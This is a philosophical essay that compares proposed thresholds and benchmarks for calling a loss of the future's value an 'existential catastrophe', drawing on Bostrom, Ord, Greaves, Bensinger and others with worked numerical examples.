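Bensinger doesn't say exactly where between 0.1% and 10% his own threshold lies. He suggests a new term, "hyperastronomical catastrophe", for anything that would destroy 5% or more of the future's value, so his threshold may be about 5%.

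### What a century's delay would cost

LZ doubted that Bostrom's wording could separate a 10% loss from a 0.1% loss, and wrote that "drastically curtail" seemed more like poetic language than a clear boundary. But LZ thought *Astronomical Waste* did imply a lower bound, meaning a size of loss definitely too small to count.

Bostrom compares two ways of increasing the number of good lives in the future. People could develop technology faster, so that humanity settles space sooner, or they could make it more likely that humanity settles space at all. Bostrom argues that a utilitarian should care far more about the probability than about the speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically shorten the delay by only years or decades. He calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

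The figure of 10 million years follows if space will support people for a billion years, with the same amount of value in each year. A delay of 10 million years then removes 1% of the time and so 1% of the value. A one-percentage-point increase in the probability of losing everything also removes 1% of the value on average. If space remains usable for longer than a billion years, only a longer delay does the same damage, which explains why Bostrom writes "over" 10 million.

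LZ takes "decades" to mean at most a hundred years. A century is one hundred-thousandth of 10 million years, so it costs one hundred-thousandth of 1%:

(100 ÷ 10,000,000) × 1% = 0.00001%, or one ten-millionth of the future's value.

Bostrom treats a delay of this length as an opportunity cost and contrasts it with existential risk, so he presumably doesn't regard it as an existential catastrophe. The threshold must therefore be higher than one ten-millionth.

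This bound of one ten-millionth excludes almost nothing. The 10% loss that Bensinger counts as existential is a million times larger, and even the 0.1% loss that he doesn't count is ten thousand times larger. Nobody in the discussion suggested that a loss of one ten-millionth could be existential, and LZ acknowledged that the bound was far below the 0.1% they had been discussing.

Bostrom's paper supports a higher bound than the one LZ drew from it. Imagine a policy that delays the settlement of space by 9 million years and lowers existential risk by one percentage point. By Bostrom's exchange rate, the policy is worth adopting. But he also says that utilitarians can simplify their goal to "Minimize existential risk!" If a delay of 9 million years were an existential catastrophe, the policy would make such a catastrophe certain, and anyone following the simplified goal would have to reject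 it. For the two pieces of advice to agree, the delay's loss of about 1% of the future's value can't be existential. This bound is nearly a hundred thousand times higher than LZ's, but it is still compatible with Bensinger's 10%.

The calculation also provides some evidence for a high threshold. Bostrom introduces existential risk in this paper as the danger of a "failure to colonize at all", which would lose nearly all of the future's value. If a typical existential catastrophe took only a tenth of that value, one percentage point of risk would reduce the future's expected value by 0.1%, and avoiding it would justify a delay of only 1 million years in a billion-year future. However, Bostrom may just have used the worst case to simplify the calculation.

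### Is a tenth large enough because the future is so large?

Even a tenth of the future could hold far more lives than have been lived so far, so it seems perverse to say that losing it would not be enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

But this argument applies just as well to tiny losses. By Bostrom's most cautious estimate in *Astronomical Waste*, which includes only biological humans, humanity loses more than 10 trillion potential lives with each second of delay, a hundred times as many as have ever been lived. If the number of lives were enough to make a loss existential, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe every second it stayed on Earth, and the term would be useless for picking out particular dangers. Anyone who wants to exclude short delays has to use ratios, as Bensinger does, and a loss of a tenth seems much smaller as a ratio than as a number of lives.

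A better defence of the low threshold is that losing 10% of the future for certain is as bad, on average, as a 10% chance of losing all of it. Anyone alarmed by Ord's estimate of a one in six existential risk this century should also be alarmed by a certain loss of 10%, which is about as bad as a large part of that risk.

This is a good reason to care about such losses, but it doesn't show that they are existential catastrophes. A one in ten chance of extinction is a very large existential *risk*, and if humanity is lucky, no catastrophe follows. A permanent 10% loss is equally bad on average, but that doesn't make it the same kind of thing as extinction itself.

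Losing 10% of the galaxies may also mean losing less value than Bensinger's example suggests, since the loss would be a full 10% only if value is proportional to resources. Bostrom notes that a future's value might depend partly on its diversity, and that each additional person might add less diversity as the population grows. If half of the future's value depends on the number of people and half on a diversity that a tenth fewer galaxies would hardly reduce, then losing 10% of the galaxies would reduce the total value by only about 5%.

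### How similar to extinction must it be?

The main reason to set the threshold high is that the term "existential catastrophe" is supposed to group extinction with outcomes about as bad. A person who would have lived to 90 but dies at 81 loses a tenth of a lifetime. Few people would put that death, tragic as it may be for the family, in the same category as the death of a newborn, who loses nearly all of one.

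A high threshold also makes existential catastrophes more similar in severity. If such a catastrophe must destroy at least 90% of the future's value, then, leaving aside fates worse than extinction, the mildest is nine tenths as bad as the worst. With a threshold of 50%, it's half as bad, and with a threshold of 10%, only a tenth as bad. A high threshold therefore makes estimates of existential risk much more informative. If an event carries a 5% existential risk, the expected loss from these catastrophes is between 4.5% and 5% of the future's value with a 90% threshold, but between 0.5% and 5% with a 10% threshold.

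Bensinger's reply, which he doesn't put in terms of similarity to extinction, is that he has more often wanted to distinguish a 40% loss from a 0.4% loss than a 90% loss from a 40% loss. This makes sense if losses are compared by powers of ten. Total loss is only ten times as bad as a 10% loss, while a 10% loss is a million times as bad as a century's delay, so 10% and 100% can look close together. Still, a tenfold difference is large in most other contexts. For example, people don't treat a 10% chance of dying in an operation as roughly the same as certain death.

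Bensinger also considers why people might expect a sharp difference between 90% and 40%. He thinks there is one for deaths, because a disaster that kills 90% of humanity seems to him much more likely to lead to extinction or permanent collapse than one that kills 40%. But he sees no similar jump for losses of the future's value. This seems right, because a permanent loss of value already includes the effects of any later collapse. Each additional percentage point lost is therefore as bad as the one before. This weakens the case for setting the threshold at exactly 90%, but it doesn't support 10% either.

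The name "existential" also counts against a low threshold. Bensinger observes that it suggests a threat to humanity's existence, and that many newcomers, once including him, assume existential risk just means extinction risk. Greaves has some sympathy with people who object to using the word for disasters that humanity survives, but suggests one could reply that these disasters still threaten the existence of something, perhaps "a flourishing future of humanity". A permanent global tyranny would rule out such a future, but losing a tenth of the possible value would not, because a future with the other 90% would still be flourishing. Many futures with half of the possible value could also be called flourishing, so this reply fits Ord's threshold better than Greaves's 50%.

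Bensinger adds that people might prefer a high threshold because they think very few events would cause a medium-sized loss, and that nearly everything worth worrying about would destroy either a tiny share of the future's value or almost all of it. Leaving out medium-sized losses would then exclude very little, and would help other people appreciate how bad existential catastrophes are. But if such losses are that rare, including them would do little harm either. The argument also depends on a factual premise that is hard to check. An unfair but permanent division of the resources in space, of the kind that *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses, might reduce the future's value by 5% or by 50%, depending on who received the resources and what they did with them.

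On balance, the arguments favour a high threshold for "existential". The category exists because of extinction, and losing a tenth or half of the future's value is too different from extinction to belong in it. Such losses would still be among the worst things that could happen, but they have no satisfactory name yet. Aird's "non-existential trajectory change" also covers trivial losses, and Bensinger's "hyperastronomical catastrophe" also covers extinction. Aird was reluctant to invent a term for losses between 5% and 90%, since people would then want terms for other ranges. He suggested that writers could call such an event a trajectory change and say roughly how large a loss they mean.

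## What is the loss measured against?

The invented coup caused a loss of 90% against one benchmark but only 54% against another, so a threshold is no use until the benchmark is fixed. One candidate is the value of the best future still open to humanity. Another is the expected value of the future just before the event, which is usually much lower. A third, which lies between these two, is the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can.

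Ord doesn't say which benchmark he uses for the loss of potential. In an endnote that Aird quotes, he calls this "a deliberate choice not to define the precise way" in which the possible futures determine humanity's potential. Which benchmark is used matters little for extinction, which leaves next to nothing by any of them, but it matters a lot for disasters that leave some chance of recovery.

### A regime with a way out

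In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example of a surveillance state that ends with a supervolcano, humanity has no chance of escape. They then change the example so that there is "only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape", and ask whether the takeover is still an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, which requires the loss to be permanent.

Both answers are awkward. Saying no seems wrong, since people have much the same reasons to prevent this regime as to prevent an inescapable one. But if the answer is yes and people eventually escape and recover, the loss wasn't permanent, and anyone who called the takeover an existential catastrophe was mistaken.

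Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore propose that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". If the chance of escape is 2% and life under the regime is worth nothing, the takeover destroys 98% of the expected value on the day it happens. That remains true even if people later escape. They treat the escape as a separate event, an existential eucatastrophe (a word borrowed from Tolkien), which leaves the future with much more expected value than it had before. They think the origin of life on Earth was probably one.

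If humanity instead loses its chance of escape, it suffers a second existential catastrophe. The takeover had already destroyed most of the future's expected value, and this loss destroys most of what remained.

The proposal is worded as "a large fraction" in the published report, but as "most" in the version that people discussed on an online forum when it came out. The forum version sets a higher threshold, since a country that lost a third of its people would have lost a large fraction of them but not most.

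Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean whatever people care about and want in the world. They intend the probabilities used to calculate expected value to be objective, meaning that they don't depend on anyone's opinion. If the probabilities were personal, a frightening but false rumour could reduce the expected value of the future by 90% and so count as an existential catastrophe.

### Greaves's test

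Greaves turns the proposal into an inequality. Let E(now) be the expected value of the future before some event C, and let E(C) be its expected value if C happens. Let E(X) be its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

The left side is how much expected value the event destroys. The square brackets contain what immediate, painless extinction would destroy, and α is the threshold, a fraction that Greaves suggests could be 90% or 50%. In words, an event is an existential catastrophe if it costs more than the fraction α of what extinction would cost. (How to work out E(C) depends on what it means for an event to bring about a loss, which is a separate problem.)

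Cotton-Barratt and Ord refer only to "expected value". Greaves specifies the value of humanity's future, because some of the value in the universe may have nothing to do with people. Suppose distant aliens will have lives worth 1,000 units whatever happens on Earth, and humanity's future is worth 50. Human extinction would reduce the total from 1,050 to 1,000, a loss of less than 5%, and so wouldn't be an existential catastrophe at any proposed threshold. Greaves's test avoids this result because the aliens' 1,000 units are in both E(now) and E(X), and cancel out. *Beyond Existential Risk* similarly measures a future by the difference that life originating with humans makes to the universe.

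The test also guarantees that extinction counts, provided humanity's future has positive expected value. If C is immediate, painless extinction, the loss is exactly 100% of the benchmark, which is more than any α below 1.

Suppose the expected value of the future is 50, the best possible future is worth 100, and extinction is worth 0. A regime then takes over the world. Humanity has a 20% chance of removing it and regaining its earlier prospects, and otherwise the future is worth nothing. The expected value is now 0.2 × 50 = 10. The takeover has destroyed 40 of the original 50, or 80%, so it is an existential catastrophe if the threshold α is 50% but not if α is 90%.

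If the chance of escape is only 1%, the expected value falls to 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. The loss is 99%, which passes both thresholds.

In cases like this, where the future is worthless unless people escape, the fraction lost is 1 minus the chance of escape, however large the original prospects were. The takeover is therefore an existential catastrophe if the chance of escape is below 10% with a threshold of 90%, or below 50% with a threshold of 50%.

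Dividing the lost expected value by the value of the best possible future isn't much use here, because the definition could then exclude extinction. With a 20% chance of escape, the loss would be 40 out of 100, but extinction would be a loss of only 50 out of 100. Extinction would then fall short of a 90% threshold, or even a 60% one, because humanity's prospects were middling to begin with.

### The best future still possible

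Another benchmark is the best possible future by itself. On this reading, which Greaves traces to Ord's endnote, humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible, and an existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces that potential.

By this benchmark, the takeover causes no loss in either version of the worked example, because people might still escape and reach the future worth 100.

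Greaves uses a case like this to reject the benchmark. In "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a worldwide totalitarian regime is very likely to last until humanity dies out, but people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. The escape hatch makes the situation slightly better, but it surely doesn't stop the takeover from being an existential catastrophe. Yet the takeover hasn't reduced the value of the best possible future by much, if at all.

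Greaves also doubts that events ever make a future strictly impossible. Someone who skips a party may miss the chance to meet a lifelong partner there, but the two could still meet some other way. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom for atom. If such remote possibilities count, no event can reduce humanity's potential, and there are no existential catastrophes.

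Counting only realistic possibilities still relies on probabilities, because a realistic possibility is just one that is probable enough. It also requires a cutoff. If the cutoff is 1%, a regime with a 1.1% chance of escape leaves humanity's potential intact and one with a 0.9% chance destroys it, although the two are almost equally bad. Measured in expected value, the losses are 98.9% and 99.1%.

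The best possible future does seem to shrink in one respect. Ord notes that entire galaxies move beyond humanity's reach each year, and puts the relative loss at about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, a delay of around 500 million years would lose a tenth of humanity's potential. So the best possible future can get worse when resources are lost, if the galaxies are really out of reach for good, but not when the chance of using them well falls.

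If potential is the set of all futures still open, it includes futures full of war, genocide and mass suffering, as Maheshwari points out in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book. It would be strange if extinction were bad partly because it ruled those out. Maheshwari suggests either counting only the good futures as potential or saying that what matters is the loss of humanity's *positive* potential.

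Either change deals with the oddity about extinction. But suppose an event makes a future of mass suffering much more likely without ruling out any good future. If humanity's potential depends only on which good futures are possible, and not on how probable they are, this event does no damage to it. Expected value handles this case better because it falls as terrible futures become more probable.

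### When a good future looks like a disaster

The best-future benchmark misses the escape-hatch regime, but it can also be far too inclusive when people use it to judge how the future turns out, and not just which futures remain possible. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that Bostrom's definition compares humanity with the most optimistic potential it could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. They find this unnatural. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, people would more readily call that a missed eucatastrophe than an existential catastrophe lasting billions of years.

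If the loss is measured against the best future, it can be enormous even without a disaster. In *“Disappointing Futures” Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*, Dickens (2020) calls a future disappointing if civilization avoids extinction, collapse and dystopia but never realizes its potential. In one example, humanity never leaves the solar system. If settling the galaxy would allow a trillion times as many happy lives as exist today, and each life counts equally, then staying home loses all but a trillionth of the possible value. Compared with the best future, this is almost exactly as bad as extinction. Dickens still treats disappointing futures as distinct from existential catastrophes, but allows that a few billion quiet years on Earth might technically count as an existential catastrophe.

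*Beyond Existential Risk* describes an even better future, "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time are wonderfully happy and free, with very little suffering among humans or animals. Its population is a trillionth of the 10²³ people at a time in Bostrom's estimate for the Virgo Supercluster. If value is proportional to the number of equally happy people, someone who uses the best future as the benchmark would have to call this utopia an existential catastrophe.

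Most people would reject that conclusion, and *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that, by common sense, the utopia has a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. It supports this with the intuition that no future is so good that it would be worth giving up a guaranteed utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. However, if people should simply maximize expected value, this intuition implies only that the utopia is worth at least 0.1% of the best future.

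Measuring the loss against expected value instead doesn't always help. If there was a 1% chance of settling the supercluster, the expected number of people at any one time was at least 10²¹, and ending up with a hundred billion still loses nearly all of that. The loss would be below 90% only if the chance of settling the supercluster had been less than about one in a hundred billion. Anyone who thinks value is proportional to population, and that settling space is a serious possibility, has to accept that being confined to a utopia on Earth is an enormous loss by either benchmark.

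The two benchmarks give different losses when the best future was always unlikely. Suppose settling space would be worth 100 and staying on Earth would be worth 5. If the chance of settling space is 95%, the expected value is 95.25, and an event that confines humanity to Earth destroys about 95% of it. If the chance is only 5%, the expected value is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 5 = 9.75, and the same event destroys only about 49% of it. The best-future benchmark gives a loss of 95% in both cases, because the best future is worth 100 and the event leaves humanity with one worth 5.

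Greaves draws a related conclusion from an abstract version of this case. If a good outcome is almost certain, failing to achieve it is an existential catastrophe, but achieving it isn't a eucatastrophe, because it barely improves on what people expected. If failure is almost certain, success is a eucatastrophe and failure isn't an existential catastrophe. At intermediate probabilities, success can both avoid an existential catastrophe and be a eucatastrophe.

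This makes the term depend on how pessimistic people have reason to be. Someone who thought humanity had almost no chance of a good future would have to say that a bad future, when it came, was not an existential catastrophe. That conclusion has some plausibility, though it sounds wrong at first. A patient certain to die within a week loses very little by dying today, however long they might once have lived. If humanity's prospects are already terrible, then either the catastrophe has already happened or the prospects have always been terrible and no event made them so.

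### If humanity did its best

The remaining benchmark is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best available course of action. Greaves finds this idea in the same endnote by Ord.

Measuring the loss by what humanity could still achieve fits the ordinary meaning of "potential" quite well. People say that a gifted but lazy student has potential, and they don't change that judgment each time the student misses a class. Aird similarly distinguishes an existential catastrophe from humanity keeping its potential but never using it well. By the expected-value benchmark, however, an event that made humanity very likely to waste its opportunities could be an existential catastrophe even if every later generation were free to do better.

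Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship, are catastrophes because humanity is not expected to act well. Assuming that humanity follows the best possible policy therefore rules out such a dictatorship from the start.

In the worked example, the expected value before the takeover was 50. Suppose it would have been 80 if humanity had acted as well as it could. After the takeover, the best course of action includes the rulers giving up power. If they could do that at once, with no lasting harm, the expected value under the best course of action is still 80, and the takeover has destroyed none of humanity's potential.

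| Benchmark | Before the takeover | After, with a 20% chance of escape | After, with a 1% chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best future still possible | 100 | 100 (no loss) | 100 (no loss) |
| Expected value | 50 | 10 (80% lost) | 0.5 (99% lost) |
| Expected value if everyone acts as well as possible | 80 | 80 (no loss) | 80 (no loss) |

One could count only what everyone except the rulers could achieve. If the best possible resistance would raise the chance of escape from 20% to 60%, the benchmark falls from 80 to 48, a loss of 40%. But this departs from Ord, who says humanity's potential is what it can achieve "through the combined actions of each and every human" (quoted by Convergence Analysis), which includes dictators. On his definition, the takeover would destroy much more potential if a machine that nobody could switch off ran the same regime, because there would be no rulers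 who could change their minds. It would be odd for the loss to depend so much on whether the rulers were human, since life under the regime could be exactly the same.

It is also unclear what the best course of action for humanity would be. Ord encourages readers to think of humanity as a single agent, but Maheshwari replies that humanity is fragmented and has no procedure for making decisions as a group. An individual can usually tell which actions are available, but whether eight billion people could all cooperate tomorrow is a different kind of question. Depending on the answer, humanity's potential could be enormous or quite modest.

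After rejecting these two readings, Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is just expected value, and that defining existential catastrophe directly in terms of expected value would be less confusing. Greaves doesn't regard the argument as watertight, and it depends on what the word "potential" is used for. In everyday speech, people can waste their potential and still have it. But if the aim is to identify events worth preventing, what matters is how much worse an event would make the future on average, which expected value measures.

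### Problems with expected value

A small chance of an extremely good future can account for nearly all of the expected value. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a future worth 9,900 and a 99% chance of a future worth 1. The expected value is about 100. An event that replaces the extremely good future with the ordinary one, and changes nothing else, destroys 99% of that expected value. Yet in 99 cases out of 100, the future would have been the same without the event, so it may seem strange to call it a catastrophe.

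The best-future benchmark doesn't avoid the problem, because the value of the best possible future falls from 9,900 to 1. Using the value of the most likely future instead, or of a typical one, would ignore any fairly unlikely danger of extinction, since the typical future would be the same with or without that danger. Taking a 10% risk of extinction seriously requires counting improbable futures, and it would be arbitrary to count only the bad ones.

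The benchmark also changes after every event. When the regime with a 20% chance of escape took over, the expected value fell from 50 to 10, an 80% loss. If the escape route then closes, the expected value falls from 10 to 0, a 100% loss. The closing is a worse existential catastrophe than the takeover by percentage, though it destroys only a quarter as much value. People who use the percentages to compare disasters at different times could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

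More seriously, the future may not have an expected value. Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that this is a real danger for people who think the value of lives adds up, regardless of where or when they occur. An expected value can fail to exist if the possible outcomes get more extreme as fast as they get less likely. For example, with a 1 in 2 chance of gaining 2 units, a 1 in 4 chance of gaining 4, a 1 in 8 chance of gaining 8 and so on, each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which therefore has no limit. If the possible losses also keep getting larger, the positive and negative terms may have no definite sum.

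If the expected value of the future before a disaster is undefined, then 90% of that value is undefined too. Wilkinson thinks that a suitable extension of expected value theory can still evaluate such prospects. Greaves allows for this sort of change, since she says that people who favour another decision theory can replace expected value with whatever that theory uses to evaluate uncertain futures. However, the replacement must do more than rank futures from better to worse, because the test also requires comparing the sizes of different losses in value.

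### Futures worse than extinction

Greaves's test uses extinction as the zero point. *Against Maxipok*, an essay from Forethought, the research organization behind *Beyond Existential Risk*, similarly explains a "drastic" curtailment of humanity's potential as one that makes the future roughly as bad as human extinction.

This is why a cruel enough tyranny can destroy more than 100% of the future's value. If the expected value falls from 50 to −25, the loss is 75, or 150% of the loss from extinction, so the event passes every threshold.

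The test also depends on how much value would be lost if humans went extinct. One commenter on Greaves's paper argues that another intelligent species would probably evolve and would be about as good as humans. For an event like the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, the commenter estimates about a 0.05% chance that no such species would appear. The commenter assumes that an intelligent species would take 132 million years to evolve on average, and that the Earth would have another billion years in which this could happen.

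If this is right, extinction destroys much less value, and other disasters are worse by comparison. Suppose humanity's future is worth 50, but a replacement species would have a future worth 40. Human extinction would then reduce the total by only 10. An event that reduced humanity's prospects from 50 to 40.5 would destroy 9.5, or 95% of the loss from extinction, and would be an existential catastrophe even though 81% of the original value remained.

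Greaves can avoid this result because "humanity" in these definitions is short for intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. The benchmark is then the end of all such life, including any species that might evolve later, which is a loss of 50. The loss of 9.5 is 19% of that. But Bostrom, in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, says that the fate of a substitute species wouldn't strictly be part of humanity's future. Anyone who uses his narrower sense of "humanity" needs to check what would come after human extinction before using extinction as the benchmark.

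### When extinction isn't a loss

In the cases so far, the future has had a positive expected value. If its expected value equals that of extinction, E(now) − E(X) is zero, and so is the threshold, which is α times that difference. Any event that lowers the future's expected value then passes the test, even if the loss is only a millionth of a unit.

If the expected value is negative, the inequality gives absurd results. Suppose the expected value is −10, extinction is worth 0, and α is 90%. The right side of the inequality is then 0.9 × (−10 − 0) = −9. An event that improves the expected value from −10 to −2 has a "loss" of −8. Since −8 is greater than −9, this large improvement counts as an existential catastrophe. Extinction doesn't count, because its "loss" of −10 is less than −9.

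The ratio is unreliable even when the expected value is slightly positive. If the future has a 50% chance of being worth 100 and a 50% chance of being worth −98, its expected value is 50 − 49 = 1. An event that shifts one percentage point of probability from the good future to the bad one lowers the expected value by 1.98, to −0.98. That is a loss of 198% from a small change in the odds. On this measure, people who think that the future could easily go either way will count many such small changes as existential catastrophes.

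Whether the expected future is good depends partly on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy concerned with how many people there should be and how good their lives are. The problem is least likely to arise on totalism, the view that an outcome's value is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. If most future lives will be good, totalism implies that extinction would be an enormous loss. Greaves notes that other views can also treat extinction as enormously bad, for reasons that may be unrelated to welfare.

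On a simple person-affecting view, painless extinction would take away only the rest of the lives of people alive now, a much smaller benchmark than the value of humanity's whole future. A disaster that ruined all of those lives would destroy most of what this view counts, so it would be existential even if later generations recovered completely. Bostrom would call it endurable.

Dickens observes that people commonly disagree about whether creating happy lives is good but agree that creating miserable ones is bad. If future misery lowers the future's value and future happiness doesn't raise it, later generations can only reduce its expected value. A long future with even a small proportion of miserable lives could easily have a negative expected value, and the inequality would no longer hold, as before.

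The same can happen on views that count happiness but give much more weight to suffering. Suppose future lives will contain 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. The future is worth 90 if the two count equally, but 100 − 110 = −10 if suffering counts eleven times as much.

Animals can create the problem even for a totalist. Dickens thinks it likely that the suffering of wild animals outweighs human happiness, and that a galaxy filled with both people and wild animals could be worse than extinction. Wild animals on Earth, though, would presumably go on suffering if humanity died out, so most of their suffering is in both E(now) and E(X), and cancels out. The suffering of farm animals, and of animals that people take to other planets, doesn't cancel out, because it wouldn't happen without people.

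Greaves accepts that the test picks out very bad events only if extinction would be enormously bad, and says people who deny that extinction would be so bad need another benchmark. If they deny it because humans harm animals, the benchmark could be the intrinsic value of the human lives that extinction would prevent, without counting the effects on animals.

This works better than one might expect. Suppose future human lives are worth 50 and the harm they do to animals is worth −60, for a total of −10. The benchmark is then 50. Extinction raises the total from −10 to 0, so it doesn't count as an existential catastrophe. A tyranny that reduces the value of human lives from 50 to 2, and harms animals just as much, lowers the total by 48, or 96% of the benchmark. With a threshold of 90%, the tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe, as it should.

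People who think that creating happy lives has no value can't use this solution, because on their view the future human lives that extinction would prevent have no positive value to measure a loss against. They could instead measure a disaster by how much suffering it adds, but then they would need to say how much added suffering makes a disaster existential, without using extinction to set the threshold.

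## Must the loss be permanent and come from one event?

Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and seems certain to last as long as humanity does, but it collapses after thirty years and people recover completely. The takeover destroyed nearly all of the future's value if we judge it ex ante, by the prospects on the day it happened, but very little if we judge it ex post, by how things turned out.

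### Judging by the outcome

Greaves considers an ex post definition, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the actual value of humanity's future. On this definition, nobody could be certain at the time that one had happened. After a takeover that left a 1% chance of escape, people could say only that there was about a 99% chance it was an existential catastrophe. They could still talk about existential risk, which would be the chance of an event that turns out to cause such a loss.

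The ex post definition also implies that seemingly harmless acts can be existential catastrophes. Greaves imagines helping somebody across the road. Small delays like this affect which people are later born, and in this case they lead, a century later, to a permanent worldwide tyranny. The help counts as an existential catastrophe because it brought about that loss.

Greaves thinks this may be the right result, because it implies nothing about how anyone should behave. Refusing to help was just as likely to lead to a tyranny by some other unpredictable route.

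One could reply that helping only *caused* a catastrophe, because the tyranny wasn't part of the act, whereas people count the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami as part of the tsunami. But this reply would also exclude standard examples such as a takeover that leads to permanent tyranny, because most of the value is lost long after the takeover and so isn't part of it.

A better reply is that nobody could have foreseen the consequences of the road crossing, whereas anyone could see that the takeover was likely to ruin the future. But Greaves points out that a definition requiring predictable harm is already close to an ex ante one. It may be more natural to use expected value.

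### Finding out about a catastrophe

An ex ante definition has to explain how an event changes the future's expected value. It can't simply compare what people reasonably expect before and after the event, because extinction would leave nobody to expect anything, and bad news can lower people's expectations without making the future worse.

In Greaves's "Secret lock-in" case, a dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim, but a resistance movement gives people hope of overthrowing it within their lifetimes. Only the inner circle knows that AI technology has made the regime permanent. If everyone else then finds out, the news is dreadful, but the discovery doesn't seem to be an existential catastrophe, because the takeover had already done the damage.

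Suppose the evidence before the discovery suggests an 80% chance that people will overthrow the regime and regain a future worth 50, and a 20% chance that the regime is permanent and the future is worth nothing. The expected value is 0.8 × 50 = 40.

One way to assess the discovery is by conditioning, which means asking what people should expect once they learn it has happened. They should expect the regime to last forever, so the expected value falls from 40 to 0. By this method, the discovery is an existential catastrophe.

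Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which asks what would happen if people made the discovery and holds fixed whatever the discovery doesn't cause. Finding evidence that a regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, just as pushing down a barometer's needle doesn't cause a storm, even though a falling needle is evidence of one. If the regime was in fact weak, it would still be weak, and the evidence would be misleading. The chances therefore stay at 80% and 20% and the expected value stays at 40, so the discovery destroys no expected value.

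This verdict assumes that the discovery doesn't affect what people do. If misleading evidence would make the resistance give up in half the cases where it would otherwise have won, the expected value would fall to 0.4 × 50 = 20. Imaging would rightly count that loss, because the discovery would have caused it.

Greaves argues that people who avoid looking for bad news, because conditioning would make the news itself a catastrophe, also give up the chance of good news. In the example, a reliable investigation has an 80% chance of raising the expected value to 50 and a 20% chance of lowering it to 0, so the average stays at the original 40. The choice between the two methods therefore affects what people call a catastrophe more than what they should do.

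However, imaging has trouble with the takeover itself, because the result depends on how one describes the event. Suppose the future was worth 50 beforehand, and the evidence suggested only a 20% chance that a takeover of this kind would be permanent. If the event is "a dictatorship takes over", the expected value falls from 50 to 40, which isn't enough for an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50% or 90%. If the event is "a permanent dictatorship takes over", the expected value falls to 0, which is enough at either threshold.

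Objective probabilities, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord have in mind, would avoid this. The real chance of escape drops to almost nothing when the regime takes over, whatever people believe, and it doesn't drop again when they learn the truth. But it's hard to say what these probabilities are. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1, and no event changes that. Greaves suggests using the kind of chance that President Kennedy meant when he put the odds of all-out nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But different sciences describe the world at different levels, and it isn't clear which level's chances we should use.

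For this reason Greaves leans towards probabilities based on evidence, though the evidence has to come from the right date. If a permanent tyranny began in 2010 and everybody knew it, the evidence in 2023 would already include it, so assuming that it happened would not lower the expected value of the future. To say in 2023 that the tyranny *was* an existential catastrophe, we have to use the evidence from before it began.

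### Enormous losses that don't last

The expected-value test doesn't require the loss to be permanent, so a temporary catastrophe can count as existential. Greaves illustrates this with a deliberately unrealistic case, "Short-lived astronomical suffering". In the 21st century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people who all live in unrelieved torture. They outnumber all the people expected to live from 2200 onwards. The sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants, and life returns to normal after 2200.

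If the rest of humanity's future is worth 100 and the victims' lives are worth −100, the total is 0. Extinction would also have left 0, so the sadist has destroyed as much value as extinction would have. Yet from 2200 onwards, humanity has the same future it would have had anyway.

Greaves suggests that one might require the loss to be permanent, to exclude such cases. The suffering in them matters no less, but a narrower definition keeps attention on the disasters that people actually worry about, in which the damage is spread over the whole future.

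In one sense, though, the sadist's damage is permanent, because it will always be true that the future from the 21st century onwards was worth 0 instead of 100. To exclude the case, Greaves suggests asking at every later date whether a large fraction of the value *from then on* is missing. In 2300 nothing is missing, so by this test the loss isn't permanent.

This stricter sense of "permanent" excludes too much. Suppose a tyranny makes the first 950 million years of a billion-year future worthless, and people then recover completely. They have lost 95% of the future, but the loss doesn't count as permanent because the last 50 million years have their full value.

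Greaves's preferred definition also brings back the problem of the regime that people unexpectedly escape from. It requires "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity", so an escape would mean that the regime's takeover hadn't been an existential catastrophe.

A more workable condition would be that the event lowers expected welfare in nearly every later period, as judged when it happens. The takeover meets this condition even if people later escape, because at the time it makes almost every future century look much worse. The sadist's crime doesn't, because the centuries after 2200 look the same as before. Greaves describes the standard cases in much the same way, as events that lower expected welfare across the whole future.

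Ord doesn't need a separate condition that the loss be permanent. He counts every future still open to humanity as part of its potential, so any fall in that potential is permanent by definition. If people recover from a disaster, that recovery was already part of their potential.

### Eleven losses of a fifth

Suppose a long run of bad decisions destroys the future's value a fifth at a time. After the first loss, 80% of the value remains. After the second, 80% of that remains, or 64%. After eleven such losses, the remaining fraction is

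0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.086, or 8.6%.

If eleven catastrophes in a row each destroyed 20% of the future value that remained, humanity would lose more than 91% of its future's value in total, which passes every threshold that anyone has proposed. But none of the eleven would count as an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50% or 90%, because each took only 20% of what was there before it.

Lowering the threshold helps only if each loss is large enough to meet it. At Bensinger's 10% threshold, each loss of a fifth counts, but a loss of 1% doesn't, even though 230 successive losses of 1% would also destroy about 90% of the value.

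One could treat the series as a single event. The version of Greaves's definition that uses objective chances makes this easy, because it only compares the future's expected value at two dates. If all eleven losses happen within a century, an existential catastrophe has occurred over that century, though perhaps not in any one decade.

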